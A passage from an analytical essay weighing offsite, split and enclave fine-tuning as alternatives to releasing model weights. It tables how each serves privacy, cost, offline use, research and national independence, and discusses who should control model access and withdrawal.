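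Tessl reported that customers could still fine-tune models from providers other than OpenAI, such as Google's Gemini and, through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft also lets current customers keep training OpenAI's GPT-4o after its normal retirement, according to davevoutila (2026) in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on the company's blog. The post also repeats an earlier promise to keep serving tuned models past that point. So a customer gains some protection when two companies sell the same closed model, even if neither releases the weights.

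### Why a company might not sell offsite tuning

All these services, including Tinker, train models on their own machines with data that customers upload. Offsite tuning would be harder to sell because of how it works.

With offsite tuning, a provider would have to give out a large share of the model's layers, all of which it keeps when it hosts the training. It would also lose the ability to read the training data and have less computing to charge for. Because base models are retired quickly, it would have to keep making new emulators. OpenAI, for example, will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, 16 months after releasing it.

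Few customers seem likely to need offsite tuning. They would have to be unwilling to upload their training data but willing to send the provider every later request. They would also have to prefer the closed model to an open one that they could tune on the same hardware and keep. A company with an unusually sensitive archive and daily requests that reveal little might still want offsite tuning if the closed model were much better than any open one.

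Good results on current models might change this, but nobody has published any. Providers have little reason to pay for the research while contracts satisfy most customers who worry about uploading their data and enclaves offer the rest protection during both training and use.

### Seven motives and three designs

The table sorts the reasons for choosing open models into seven groups and compares how well the three designs serve them. "In part" means a user would get some of what open weights provide.

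| What the user wants | Offsite tuning | Split fine-tuning | Enclave fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adaptation** | In part; some loss of quality, and the provider must accept the adapter | Yes, unless the user adds a disguise that lowers quality | Yes, within the agreed program |
| **Data privacy** | In part; covers training data but not later requests | In part; the provider can often reconstruct text from activations | Yes, if the hardware holds |
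| **Lower prices** | No; one company sets the price | No | No |
| **Working offline** | No | No | Yes, on the user's premises, if the program needs no renewed permission |
| **Protection against withdrawal or silent change** | No | No | Change: yes, through attestation. Withdrawal: only on the user's premises and without renewed permission |
| **Inspection and research** | In part; some original layers, but never the whole model | In part; activations at one or two points | In part; analyses that the provider has approved |
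| **National independence** | No | No | In part; the data can stay in the country, but the model's owner may be abroad |

Open weights lower prices mainly through competition. Any cloud company can run an open model and undercut its rivals, but only the owner of a closed model and its licensees can sell access to it. Mozilla reports that open models account for about a third of AI usage but only 4% of the revenue. That fits with competition keeping prices low, although some of the gap must come from people who run the models themselves and pay nobody for access. A closed provider could match those prices, but customers would depend on its goodwill.

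Many organisations want AI on their own premises for reasons that have little to do with open weights. In Cloudian's *Enterprise AI Infrastructure Survey* (2026), nearly 79% of 203 IT decision makers had already moved some AI work out of the public cloud, though Cloudian sells storage for such systems and so has an interest in a high number. An encrypted closed model on its own server would satisfy an organisation that cares only about where its data goes.

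Such a server is also the only one of these arrangements that could work without a connection. Shevlane accepts that some uses, such as driverless cars, must work offline. He suggests time-limited licence keys as one way to give the developer some control, but calls local deployment "an uphill struggle" because the user owns the machine.

How well these designs serve researchers depends on the kind of research. Bucknall and Trager found that current evaluations mostly depend on querying a model, preferably after fine-tuning it, so a hosted service may be enough for them. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its answers, often requires reading and changing the model's internal numbers. Shevlane suggests that the researcher could send the developer an analysis program and get back only the results. An enclave could run the program and return the results without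 the developer seeing them.

This would suit a standard test better than exploratory work, in which each result determines the next experiment. The developer would have to approve one program after another, and the output limits that stop the weights from leaking would also restrict what the researcher can see. The company under study would also decide who counts as a researcher. To avoid this, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) calls for governments to set up an independently mediated access program. Open weights don't meet every need either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that studying where a model's biases come from requires its training data.

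National independence is the hardest goal to meet without releasing the weights. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work. An enclave in a local data centre might comply with such a rule, but the country would still depend on a foreign company for the model and on foreign manufacturers for the attestation. If a government ordered the provider to stop serving that country, the provider could withhold its keys.

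A downloaded model would keep working in that situation, but open weights don't remove every political risk. In the Fierce Network article, Shekar Ayyar of the networking company Arrcus warns that Western users could be blocked from using Chinese models, as happened with Huawei's equipment. Their own governments would impose the block, and having the weights wouldn't make it legal to use them.

### Who gets the last word

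Some users want open weights because nobody can withdraw them, and Amodei objects to open weights for the same reason. An engineering improvement can't satisfy both sides, because a provider that can switch off the hospital's model when it discovers a danger can also do so when the model stops making money.

Contracts can narrow the disagreement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. A hospital could ask for more, such as five years of guaranteed service with exceptions only for specified dangers. The hospital would then depend on the provider staying in business and on a court enforcing the promise, but such a guarantee would be enough for many customers.

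A related dispute is over who decides how models behave. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model alone sets the limits of acceptable behaviour, even though a growing part of public life may depend on the model. Shevlane answers that releasing the weights doesn't give people a say in those limits. It lets each person use the model as they please, but gives them no power over how others use it. He also doesn't expect the weakest to gain most. Handcuffs are widely available but mainly help the police, who are legally permitted to use them, and employees can't use workplace surveillance software on their bosses.

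He would have governments set rules for access, or have an independent body host models from many developers and decide who may do what with them. That would address the complaint that a single company has too much power, but it would not reassure people who distrust the government or the independent body. They want open weights so that they can ignore both.

The substitution argument's conclusion also doesn't follow from its premises. Even if most people wanted open weights only for customization and could get it another way, the remaining users and those who benefit from competition and outside research would still lose something if the weights were withheld. Whether that loss is justified depends on how much harm a release would do. Small losses to other users would be reason enough to publish a model with little potential for harm, but a developer might be right to withhold the weights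 of a very dangerous one even if no design could replace them.

If a model's owner would never publish its weights, the hospital must choose between these designs and an ordinary hosted service. An enclave or an undisguised split is useful here, even without matching open weights, if it lets the hospital adapt a better model than it could download, on terms the hospital can accept.
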